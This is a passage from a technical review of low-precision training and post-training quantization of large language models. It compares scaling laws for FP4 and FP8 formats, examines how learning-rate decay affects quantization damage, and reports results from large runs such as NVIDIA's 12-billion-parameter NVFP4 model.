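| NVFP4, one scale per 16 × 16 square | 1.22% | not tested | 1.41% | 1.69% |

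Rounding the forward pass reduces model quality more than rounding the backward pass, and most of Quartet II's advantage over NVIDIA's recipe comes from its finer scales in the forward pass. MS-EDEN and the older rotation method perform about equally well.

Quantizing the backward pass raises the loss less when the forward pass is also quantized. MS-EDEN, a backward method, adds about 0.012 to the loss when the forward pass runs in BF16, but only 0.005 when the forward pass runs in 4 bits. The other two backward methods follow the same pattern. Kim and colleagues' law does not include this interaction and predicts an increase of 0.0076 in both cases.

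### Where 8 bits overtake 4 bits

The fitted constants make it possible to calculate the budget at which MXFP8 in both passes becomes better than NVFP4 in both passes. Assume that MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast as BF16, the value Kim and colleagues take from NVIDIA's measurements of single multiplications, and that NVFP4 runs 3 times as fast. Minimizing the law over N and D, with the constants from the model-size fit, gives the frontier

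L − E = 3.62 × 10^4·(m·C)^(−0.2416) + ε,

where m is again s·ρ_N·ρ_D, ε is the sum of the two persistent errors, and C is the cost of the run, expressed as the number of BF16 operations that would take equally long. For NVFP4 with MS-EDEN, m = 3 × 0.922 = 2.77 and ε = 0.0227. For MXFP8, m = 1.8 × 0.987 × 0.998 = 1.77 and ε = 0.0025.

The two frontiers cross where the benefit of the larger m equals the difference between the persistent errors:

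3.62 × 10^4·C^(−0.2416)·(1.77^(−0.2416) − 2.77^(−0.2416)) = 0.0227 − 0.0025.

The bracket on the left is 0.0887 and the right side is 0.0202, so C is about 3.4 × 10^21. With the constants from the other fit, the crossing is at 2.7 × 10^21. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison, which is calculated from their constants. Because C measures BF16-equivalent compute, the runs perform more operations than C indicates. The MXFP8 run performs about 6 × 10^21 operations, with 5 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and the NVFP4 run performs about 10^22, with 6.7 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens.

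The largest runs in the sweep performed about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, so the crossing is at 40 to 60 times the largest budget tested. The crossing budget is also very sensitive to the inputs because it varies as the difference in persistent errors to the power −4.1. Halving the difference would move the crossing to about 6 × 10^22 operations. With plain stochastic rounding in the backward pass, the crossing would fall to 4 × 10^20. The assumed speeds matter as much. If NVFP4 ran only 2.5 times as fast as BF16, MXFP8 would become better at about 4 × 10^20 operations.

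### Mixing precisions

Near that crossing, mixing the two formats is better than using either one for both passes. Quantizing the backward pass gives more speedup and, in this law, a smaller penalty, so that pass should stay at 4 bits up to larger compute budgets. Kim and colleagues find that, with an NVFP4 speedup of 3, the best forward format changes from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at about 10^20 BF16-equivalent operations, and the best backward format makes the same change at about 5 × 10^22. This contradicts Quartet's law and Kumar and colleagues' law, in which the best precision doesn't depend on the budget. The table shows the loss above E for each combination of formats, calculated from the fitted constants.

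| Forward and backward format | m | ε | C = 10^20 | C = 10^22 | C = 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 and BF16 | 1 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.175 | 0.058 |
| MXFP8 and MXFP8 | 1.77 | 0.0025 | 0.466 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| MXFP8 and NVFP4 | 2.42 | 0.0097 | 0.440 | 0.151 | 0.056 |
| NVFP4 and NVFP4 | 2.77 | 0.0227 | 0.439 | 0.160 | 0.068 |

The forward switch is at only slightly more than twice the operations of the largest runs, but the backward switch is at several hundred times as many.

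The overlap between forward and backward damage makes both switches less certain. With an 8-bit forward pass, the penalty for a 4-bit backward pass is probably closer to the 0.012 measured with BF16 than to the 0.0076 in the law. Using 0.012 would raise the forward switch to about 7 × 10^20 and lower the backward switch to about 8 × 10^21. The combination of 8 bits forward and 4 bits backward would then be best over a tenfold range of budgets instead of a 500-fold one. The 0.012 comes from a single model size, but a law with an interaction term could clearly change which precisions are recommended.

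A developer can also vary precision from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues model this by interpolating between the losses of the two uniform choices:

L = L_1 + (L_2 − L_1)·p^(γ_S),

where L_1 is the loss with every block in the higher precision, L_2 the loss with every block in the lower one, and p the share of blocks in the lower precision. The exponent γ_S depends on which blocks keep the higher precision. A high exponent means that the first blocks to change cost little.

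| Pass | Blocks kept in MXFP8 | γ_S | Share of the loss gap with half the blocks in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | First and last | 1.10 | 47% |
| Forward | Middle | 1.00 | 50% |
| Backward | First and last | 1.60 | 33% |
| Backward | Middle | 0.50 | 71% |

In the forward pass, the choice of blocks hardly matters, and lowering the precision of half the blocks does about half the damage of lowering it in all of them. In the backward pass, keeping the first and last blocks at higher precision avoids two thirds of the damage while half the blocks still run in 4 bits. The loss rises slowly at first as p increases, but the savings grow in proportion to p, so the best backward setting moves gradually from 4 to 8 bits as the budget grows. Exponents fitted on the three smaller sizes predicted the mixed 910-million-parameter runs with a typical error of 0.003.

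The budget calculation applies the backward exponents to MS-EDEN, although they come from runs with plain stochastic rounding. If MXFP8 is slower than assumed, at 1.6 or 1.4 times the BF16 speed, NVFP4 stays preferable up to larger budgets, and this limit is still higher for the backward pass than for the forward pass.

### A floor or a slowly shrinking gap

The sweep cannot show whether the persistent errors are constant. Under the fitted law, the gap between NVFP4 and BF16 falls by 18 percent, from 0.039 to 0.032, between the sweep's smallest model on the shortest run and its largest model on 29.9 billion tokens. In Chen and colleagues' law, the error shrinks slowly with model size and grows slowly with data, with no constant term. That law implies a fall of 17 percent over the same range. Kim and colleagues tested their law against Quartet's law and variants of their own, but not against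 a law of this form.

The distinction matters less than one might expect for the choice between 4 and 8 bits. If the NVFP4 gap starts at 0.032 in the largest run and then follows Chen and colleagues' exponents, MXFP8 still overtakes NVFP4, but at about 6 × 10^21 BF16-equivalent operations instead of 3.4 × 10^21. This estimate is rough because those exponents come from a sweep that rounded only the forward pass, to 4-bit integers. MXFP8 eventually overtakes NVFP4 whenever the gap shrinks more slowly than the rest of the loss. For 4 bits to be better at every budget, the gap would have to shrink at least as fast as the rest of the loss, as it would under a pure multiplier.

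The distinction matters more for the choice between MXFP8 and BF16. If MXFP8's fitted error of 0.0025 is constant, BF16 becomes the better choice at around 10^26 operations. But that error is no larger than the law's typical prediction error, so the fit gives little reason to expect BF16 to overtake MXFP8.

In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also ran both passes in 4 bits, in an Ant Group sweep of mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 324 million parameters. In their fits, the gap to BF16 shrinks as compute grows but does not close, even at the largest budgets they considered. The remaining gap could be a floor or a term that is still slowly shrinking.

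A floor could also depend on the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues trace part of the gap to the spacing of the E2M1 grid. Because the grid becomes coarser above 2, every number between 1.75 and 2.5 rounds to 2. These numbers average 2.125 if they are evenly spread, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average, and the shrinkage multiplies from layer to layer. An evenly spaced 4-bit grid doesn't have this bias. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching to an evenly spaced grid and rotating the inputs of all three multiplications, instead of only those for the weight gradient, cut the excess loss from 1.26 to 0.97 percent. But current 4-bit training hardware is built around E2M1, so developers can't yet get the full speedup with an evenly spaced grid.

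The last part of training may be responsible for some of the floor as well. Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, analysed gradient descent with stochastic rounding. With learning rate η, gradient g, curvature matrix H and rounding noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, one step changes the loss on average by

−η·‖g‖² + ½·η²·(gᵀHg + σ²·tr H).

With the best learning rate, the improvement per step is ‖g‖⁴/(2·(gᵀHg + σ²·tr H)). This shrinks with the square of the gradient when there is no noise, but with the fourth power once the noise term dominates, so training nearly stalls even though the gradient is unbiased. The team puts the threshold where the typical gradient entry is √3 times the noise. The noise doesn't necessarily shrink as the model improves, because rounding acts on the gradients of individual tokens, which can stay large when their average is small.

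When Chmiel and colleagues switched a 60-million-parameter model to higher-precision gradients partway through training, the gap to the baseline closed at once. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with both passes in 4 bits, which left a small gap in loss. A short final phase with a 4-bit forward pass and a BF16 backward pass closed that gap completely. Because the forward pass stayed in 4 bits, this result is hard to reconcile with a persistent forward error of 0.015, although part of the improvement could come from the additional steps.

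Kim and colleagues used the same formats throughout training and a learning rate tuned for BF16, so their persistent errors apply to runs that don't finish in higher precision. If the last tenth of a run used a BF16 backward pass, the speedup would fall from 3 to about 2.65. If that removed the persistent errors and left ρ_N at 0.922, the product of speedup and ρ_N would be 2.4, compared with 1.8 for MXFP8, and 4-bit training would outperform MXFP8 at every compute budget.

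Other comparisons also show how much the gap depends on the recipe. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), adding one component cut the excess loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 0.94 to 0.59 percent after 60 billion tokens. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports excess losses from 0.87 to 2.88 percent for different 4-bit implementations at 8 billion parameters. The best recipe may not be clear from short runs. Kim and colleagues' longest runs stopped at 35.8 billion tokens, but in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, the ranking of recipes settled only well past 150 billion, and those that ended up worse often looked better early on.

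## Evidence from quantizing finished models

With post-training quantization, researchers can test one trained model at every bit width and with every rounding method, so large studies take little compute. Comparing each rounded model's loss with that of its own 16-bit original also removes the ordinary effects of model size and training data. But the weights were not trained to compensate for rounding, so the increase in loss isn't comparable with that in the training sweeps. If the increase grows with the amount of training data, a developer who plans to release a 4-bit model may have to train it differently.

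### Accuracy per bit of memory

*The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) was the first large study of how best to use a fixed amount of memory, for example whether to store 30 billion parameters at 8 bits or 60 billion at 4 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on released models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, kept the activations at 16 bits, and measured average accuracy on four language tasks.

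For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose as precision fell from 16 bits to 4, then dropped at 3 bits. Four bits was best for almost every model family and size. Only the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model did better at 3 bits, and the difference was slight and not significant. The curves of accuracy against total bits were nearly parallel across precisions, except at 3 bits. Rounding would produce parallel curves if it had the same effect as multiplying the parameter count by a constant.

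The rounding method mattered too. Giving each block of 64 weights its own scale, instead of each block of 1,024, adds 0.24 bits per weight but improved 4-bit accuracy almost as much as a fifth bit would have. At 3 bits, the largest OPT and Pythia models scored close to chance. Keeping the 2 percent of dimensions with the worst outliers in 16 bits made these models stable again, but they were still less accurate than 4-bit models that used the same amount of memory.

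Dettmers and Zettlemoyer did not vary how long each model trained, so their results could not reveal an effect of training data.

### A penalty that grows with data

Kumar and colleagues did vary it. They took the 16-bit models from their training sweep and rounded the weights with GPTQ. This method uses sample text to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. The added loss fits

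δ = C_T·(D^(γ_D)/N^(γ_N))·e^(−P/γ),

with C_T = 0.0598, γ_D = 0.507, γ_N = 0.344 and γ = 0.591, where P is the number of bits after rounding. Ten times the data multiplies the penalty by 3.2, ten times the parameters divides it by 2.2, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The formula explains 97 percent of the variation in the measured penalties.

Kumar and colleagues describe the penalty as roughly a function of tokens per parameter, but because γ_D is larger than γ_N, it also grows with model size at a fixed ratio, as N^0.16. At 20 tokens per parameter, it doubles between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Overtraining raises it much more, about tenfold between 20 and 2,000 tokens per parameter.

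More data lowers the 16-bit loss through the term B·D^(−β) and raises the penalty. The rounded model is at its best where the two effects cancel:

β·B·D^(−β−1) = γ_D·C_T·N^(−γ_N)·e^(−P/γ)·D^(γ_D−1).

Solving for D gives the critical data size, beyond which further training makes the rounded model worse:

D_crit = (β·B·N^(γ_N)·e^(P/γ)/(γ_D·C_T))^(1/(γ_D+β)).

The table shows the values that follow from the published constants.

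| Bits per weight | Critical data size, 30 million parameters | Critical data size, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 billion tokens | 0.11 trillion tokens |
| 4 | 89 billion | 0.57 trillion |
| 5 | 480 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| 8 | 76 trillion | 490 trillion |

These figures are rough because the team fitted its exponential terms with offsets that the printed formula omits, which could change every entry by a factor of about three, and because the second column extrapolates 30-fold in model size. Only the 3-bit entry for the smallest model lies within the sweep, which stopped at 26 billion tokens. At that setting, the loss after rounding did rise with more data.

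At 8 bits, the critical size is far larger than any realistic training run. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect becomes noticeable at about 5 bits, and dominant below that, for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. If the law held for Llama-3-8B, which is larger than the models it was fitted to, more than nine tenths of that model's roughly 16 trillion training tokens would have made its 4-bit version worse.

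The trend appeared not only with GPTQ but also with AWQ, another method that uses sample text, and with simple rounding to the nearest value, though the fitted constants differed somewhat. It also appeared when the learning-rate schedule for the 30-million-parameter model changed from a cosine curve to a straight line.

Kumar and colleagues then rounded the models that had trained in low precision. Here two effects compete. Training with rounding makes the weights more tolerant of it, but it also lowers the effective parameter count, which raises the penalty. The first effect is larger, so these models lose less when rounded further. For each part of the model, the law multiplies the penalty by

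1 − e^(−c·(P_train − P)),

where c is a fitted constant. The factor is zero when the two precisions are equal. It rises quickly as they separate, so most of the protection disappears if the final rounding is even slightly coarser than the rounding in training. This extended law explains 90 percent of the variation over more than 1,000 combinations of training and final precision.

### Checkpoints from released models

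Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar law with larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. The team took 20 checkpoints from each of six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, stopping at 206 billion tokens so that no text was repeated. They rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and fitted

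δ = 0.017·D^0.525/(N^0.226·P^5.50).

The data exponent is almost the same as Kumar and colleagues' 0.507. AWQ and a third method, bitsandbytes, gave similar trends. The same functional form, with new constants, also fitted released Llama and Qwen models.

The law predicts that 4-bit rounding adds 0.2 to the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters once it has been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An increase of that size lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 20 percent. Larger models reach it after more training, at 4.5 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters, 17 trillion for 70 billion and 48 trillion for 405 billion. For models trained on 100 trillion tokens, the law predicts that 4-bit rounding adds about 1.1 to the loss with 7 billion parameters and 0.4 with 405 billion. On this view, 4-bit rounding works well today only because large models are undertrained.

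Ouyang and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. Early in training, weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to tolerate such changes. Late in training, the weights barely move, and rounding pushes them outside the narrow range of their recent values. But the weights move less late in training because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is lower by then. In a Pythia run, the learning rate falls as the token count rises, so it is impossible to tell from these checkpoints whether the lower learning rate or the higher token count causes the damage.

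### The learning-rate explanation

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, separated the effect of more training data from that of learning rate decay by studying models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In this schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only near the end. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained this way on 11 trillion tokens. Its 4-bit quantization error rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant until about 10 trillion tokens, whereas both data laws predict that it should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion. The error increased sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

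In the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, 3-bit error also rose as the learning rate fell. It grew gradually while the learning rate followed a slow cosine curve, then steeply during a short final decay. Error in Amber and Apertus also increased as the learning rate fell, but less regularly. Amber's 4-bit error rose sharply around a brief spike in its 16-bit validation loss, and Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the start.

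In a controlled experiment, the team then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and ended the run at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens, with a separate decay phase for each. The 4-bit quantization error after decay was about the same at every length, whereas Kumar and colleagues' exponent predicts that it would triple. The team also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with both learning-rate schedules. With cosine decay, the error again grew with data. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model.

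Other training choices changed the quantization error. Of two models with similar 16-bit loss, the one trained with a higher peak learning rate degraded less when quantized, and a 300-billion-token run of OLMo2-7B gave the same result. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase instead of decaying the learning rate. The averaged model was worse than the decayed models at 16 bits but matched or beat all of them at 3 bits.

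Training stages after pretraining also affect quantization error. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the 3-bit error, later reasoning training greatly increased it, and fine-tuning on instructions and preferences lowered it again. No law based only on N, D and P can predict these changes.

### Why a lower learning rate could increase the damage

A likely mechanism is the curvature of the loss. Rounding shifts the weights by a small vector Δ. Near the end of training the gradient is small, so the loss rises by about ½·ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the rounding errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average rise is

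½·σ²·tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. The rounding method and bit width determine σ², and training determines tr H.

The first factor explains how quickly the damage grows as the number of bits falls. On a symmetric integer grid, the largest level is 7 at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits, so going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the squared error by (7/3)² = 5.4, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9. The damage grows by a factor of 5.4 for each bit removed in Kumar and colleagues' law, and by factors of 4.9 and 9.3 for the same two steps in Ouyang and colleagues' law. This agreement is surprisingly close, given that the argument assumes independent errors and GPTQ does not produce them.

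The second factor links the damage to the learning rate. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, and in practice the curvature tends to rise to that limit during training. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore lets the curvature rise as much as tenfold. Language models are trained with Adam on random batches of data, so this is only a rough guide, but the measurements are consistent with it. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model, tr H stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as it decayed, closely following the quantization error.

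Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in larger models. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. For SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the rate fell. They caution that this correlation does not prove that lowering the rate causes the increase.

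Experiments that change the curvature on purpose provide stronger evidence. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss is flat. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM reduced the loss added by quantizing to 4 bits from 0.14 to 0.08. For the longest runs, it reduced the added loss by a factor of two to three.

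SAM roughly doubles the compute per step, but using it only during the decay phase kept much of the benefit for about 10 percent more compute. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, by applying SAM during the final 50 billion. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the ordinary model's average benchmark score from 43.2 to 38.9, while the SAM model scored 40.6 at 4 bits. Most of that advantage comes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the ordinary model scored 21.6 at 4 bits and the SAM model scored 35.2. On the other nine tasks, the 4-bit models scored below the ordinary 16-bit model by an average of 2.3 points without SAM and 1.9 points with it.

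### Separating data from schedule

The studies disagree partly because they vary the amount of data in different ways.

| Study | Source of the different token counts | Learning rate | Added loss as tokens increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Separate runs | Full cosine decay from the same peak | Grows |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Checkpoints partway through each run | Lower in later checkpoints | Grows |
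| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, SmolLM3 | Checkpoints from one run | Constant, then decay | Roughly flat, then jumps |
| Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, 160 million parameters | One constant-rate run with several endings | Full decay from the same peak | Roughly unchanged |
| Watts and colleagues | Separate runs | Full decay, from a lower peak in longer runs | Grows |

Ouyang and colleagues' design is the weakest for separating the effect of token count from that of learning rate, because the two change together. Kumar and colleagues' design is better because every run finishes its learning-rate decay, but a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which may give the curvature more time to rise. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' repeat of Kumar and colleagues' experiment is the most informative comparison, because it varies the schedule at the same model sizes. Its result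 favours the learning rate as the main cause.

Data still seems to have some direct effect. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw error rise slightly even at a constant learning rate, and the growth in error persisted in their 70-million-parameter model. For the same number of tokens, that model is more overtrained than the 160-million-parameter one, so a direct effect of data should be easiest to see there. Their 160-million-parameter runs stop at about 625 tokens per parameter, and the effect could return in longer runs.

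Watts and colleagues trained models on up to 3,200 tokens per parameter and found that rounding to 4 bits did much more damage after long runs, including those with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. But they had tuned the peak learning rate at each length for the lowest 16-bit loss. For the 60-million-parameter model, the best peak fell from 0.001 at 200 tokens per parameter to 0.0003 at 3,200. When they raised the peak in the longest run to ten times its best value, rounding did less damage, though the 16-bit loss got worse.

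More data can increase quantization damage indirectly, because longer training favours a lower learning rate, which makes the model more sensitive to rounding. A developer who tunes every run for 16-bit loss would see the damage grow with data even if data had no direct effect. Measuring the direct effect would require training models to thousands of tokens per parameter with the same peak learning rate and decay phase.

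### Pruning finished models

Pruning a finished model changes its weights, like quantization, so higher curvature should make pruning more harmful too. Watts and colleagues leave testing this to future work, and existing evidence on pruning does not separate the effect of data from that of learning rate.

Two trends in pruning resemble those for quantization. Frantar and colleagues cite an earlier finding from SparseGPT, a method that prunes in one step, that larger models are much easier to prune. Huang and colleagues estimated how much retraining a pruned model needs to match its dense original, and found that the amount rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens per parameter in the original training. Their comparison mixes GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models, which differ in much more than training length, and some estimates are extrapolations because full recovery took too long to run.

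When a pruned model is retrained, its loss follows a predictable curve. *P² Law* (2024) adapted the Chinchilla formula to pruned Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, and the resulting law also predicted losses for larger models, longer retraining and higher pruning rates. The law covers only recovery after pruning, so it doesn't show whether longer original training makes pruning more harmful.

Whether pruning a model and then retraining it works better than training a smaller one from scratch depends on the kind of pruning. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned models with models of the same size trained from scratch. When the models trained from scratch received only as much training as the pruned models received after pruning, the pruned models were better, though their lead shrank as more weights were removed. When the models trained from scratch received extra tokens to match the pruned models'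 total, including tokens used before pruning, they overtook models that had lost whole structures, such as rows of a matrix, but not models that had lost individual weights. The pruned models still used more compute in total, because the larger original model needs more compute to process each token.

### A scaling effect or a property of the recipe

The training recipe largely determines how quantization error changes over a run. The rounding method affects the size of the error but does not explain why the damage grows in some studies and not in others. Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al. each found growth with three methods, and Catalan-Tatjer et al. found the jump during learning-rate decay with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes.

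For a fixed training recipe, the damage from quantization can still follow a regular scaling law, which fits small models well. But changing the recipe can shift that law substantially. Under Kumar and colleagues' exponent, SAM's two- to threefold reduction in damage is as large as the reduction from training on four to nine times fewer tokens. The critical data size also depends on the learning rate, so the values in the table above apply only to models trained like those in the sweep.

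The evidence therefore suggests that most of the growth in quantization loss comes from how developers train, though in heavily overtrained models more data also has a smaller, direct effect. It gives little support to forecasts that 4-bit rounding will fail at 100 trillion tokens. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model should choose the learning rate and its decay based on the loss after rounding, because the settings with the lowest 16-bit loss can produce a worse 4-bit model.

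## Large training runs and measured speed

The scaling laws from the precision sweeps were fitted to models with at most 4 billion parameters, mostly trained on 100 billion tokens or fewer. Production runs use far more compute, and some failures of low precision appear only at that scale. Few developers can afford to repeat such a run, so most reports compare one low-precision model with one higher-precision model. A single comparison measures the loss gap but can't show how much of it comes from a multiplier and how much from a persistent error. Large runs also show how much time low precision saves in practice, which is usually much less than the chips' rated speed suggests.

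### Eight-bit training

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8 on Intel chips. Its loss followed that of a BF16 run for about 200 billion tokens and then diverged. Earlier tests of FP8 had stopped at 100 billion tokens, too early to reveal the problem.

The team traced the failure to SwiGLU, a function in each feed-forward block that computes two quantities from the same input, each with its own weight vector, and multiplies them. If the vectors point in the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input. The team proved that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pushes the two vectors toward being equal or opposite when inputs are large. In one channel, their correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, and occasional huge activations followed.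 The FP8 software chose each scale from the values in previous steps, so a sudden spike exceeded the format's range.

Keeping the SwiGLU output in BF16 stabilized training up to 2 trillion tokens. Giving each channel of that output its own scale also stabilized training and was faster, though the first version of the paper shows this method only up to about 300 billion tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 was the first open large model to use FP8 training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Before the main run, its developers compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the losses differed by less than 0.25 percent, or less than 0.005 at a loss of 2. This result is consistent with no error, and also with the error of about 0.003 that Kim and colleagues' law implies for MXFP8 at this scale.

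DeepSeek's scheme gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale, whereas earlier schemes had at best one scale per row, according to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024). DeepSeek also used the more precise E4M3 format in the backward pass, and it frequently moved partial sums to 32 bits because NVIDIA's FP8 circuits added numbers with only 14 bits. *To FP8 and Back Again* treats the need for such custom software as a sign that the earlier schemes were too unstable to save money.

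Training in FP8 could still easily go wrong. *Apertus* (2025) reports switching the 8-billion-parameter version of its open model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26 percent, but the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then stayed stable for about 300 billion tokens until the loss rose much more, and the team undid the change. In *μnit Scaling* (2025), a standard 13-billion-parameter model failed to converge in FP8, while a model with redesigned scaling trained as well in FP8 as in BF16.

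### A 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* extended such comparisons to 4 bits. The company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarize earlier text in a fixed-size memory. In the NVFP4 run, NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, or 16 percent of the linear layers. It also kept the attention computation, the embeddings and the output layer in higher precision.

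The NVFP4 loss was less than 1 percent above the FP8 loss for the first 80 percent of training, while the learning rate was constant. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 percent as the learning rate fell, but most benchmark averages were close.

| Benchmark group | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Math | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
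| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The lower code score may be noise. It is 4.8 percent below the FP8 score in relative terms, and in later NVIDIA experiments with other models, code scores differed by 5.6 to 6.8 percent between repeated runs of the same recipe. NVIDIA ran the benchmarks in BF16 for both models, so the scores don't reflect any quality lost by running the finished model in 4 bits.

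In a second comparison, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, loss was about 1.5 percent higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. Both formats have the same rated speed on NVIDIA's chips, so at this scale NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scale factors cut training time by about a quarter.

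### Returning to higher precision

NVIDIA then tested whether the 12-billion-parameter model could recover the lost quality. At 8.2 trillion tokens, just after the learning rate began to fall, the team switched copies of the run from NVFP4 to BF16 in one or both passes.

| Switched to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training | Final loss gap to FP8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.5% |
| Backward pass only | No improvement |
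| Forward pass only | 0.5% |
| Both passes | None |

Switching for less than the last 1 percent of training also removed much of the gap, though not all of it.

A run that stays in 4 bits throughout may still have a persistent error, but the error disappears once the rounding stops, so the rounding does not permanently damage the weights. A developer who plans to run the finished model in 8 or 16 bits can therefore avoid this error. If the finished model will run in 4 bits, the rounding in the forward pass happens every time it is used.

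The experiment is also consistent with two findings by Kim and colleagues. In their work, the forward pass accounts for about two thirds of NVFP4's total persistent error, and switching the forward pass removed about two thirds of NVIDIA's gap. They found that backward rounding does less additional damage when the forward pass is already in 4 bits, which would explain why switching only the backward pass didn't help. Chmiel and colleagues had closed the gap in a 7-billion-parameter model by switching only the backward pass. NVIDIA could not reproduce that benefit, and the two recipes differ in too many ways to tell why.

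If NVFP4 training runs 3 times as fast as BF16, doing the last 18 percent of a run in BF16 lowers the overall speedup to 2.2. Switching only the forward pass to BF16 for that part of the run lowers it to 2.7. Even 2.2 is more than the 1.8 that Kim and colleagues assume for MXFP8, so the crossover calculated from their law would not occur.

### Recipes compared over a trillion tokens

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a 4-bit training recipe matter in longer runs. They trained two NVIDIA models on up to 1 trillion tokens: a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion (3 billion active).

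Their best recipe follows Quartet II, but it uses MS-EDEN rounding only for gradients and, like NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, keeps the last part of the network in BF16. The dense model's final training loss was less than 1.2 percent above that of its BF16 version, and the expert model's was less than 0.81 percent above. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, these gaps were about 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. Three repeated runs of that recipe differed by at most 0.06 percent, so the improvements are much larger than the variation between runs.

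Each change helped, but better rounding in the backward pass helped most. Kim and colleagues had found that finer scales in the forward pass mattered most. Their comparison used 12.8 billion tokens and this one used 400 billion, so the results may differ because gradient errors take longer to show their full effect.

Better rounding could not remove the need to keep some layers in higher precision. The dense model trained normally with the last 15 percent of the network in BF16, but with every layer in 4 bits it diverged after 300 billion tokens, far beyond the length of most sweeps. Neither a multiplier nor a persistent error can describe this failure, because both assume that training converges.

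The lower loss brought little visible gain on benchmarks. The expert model's MMLU score rose from 67.5 to 68.4 percent, slightly more than the variation between repeated runs. Its average scores in math, code and common sense fell slightly, by amounts within that variation.

### Released models trained in 4 bits

NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training for two models it released in 2026. Both are mixtures of experts with Mamba and attention layers, and both follow the recipe in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the model family's white paper.

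*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, trained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. The last 15 percent of the network, the attention projections and several smaller parts stayed in BF16, and one type of Mamba layer ran in MXFP8. At 19 trillion tokens, the team switched a copy of the model to MXFP8 and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. Its loss improved but its benchmark scores did not, so the team completed the main run in NVFP4.

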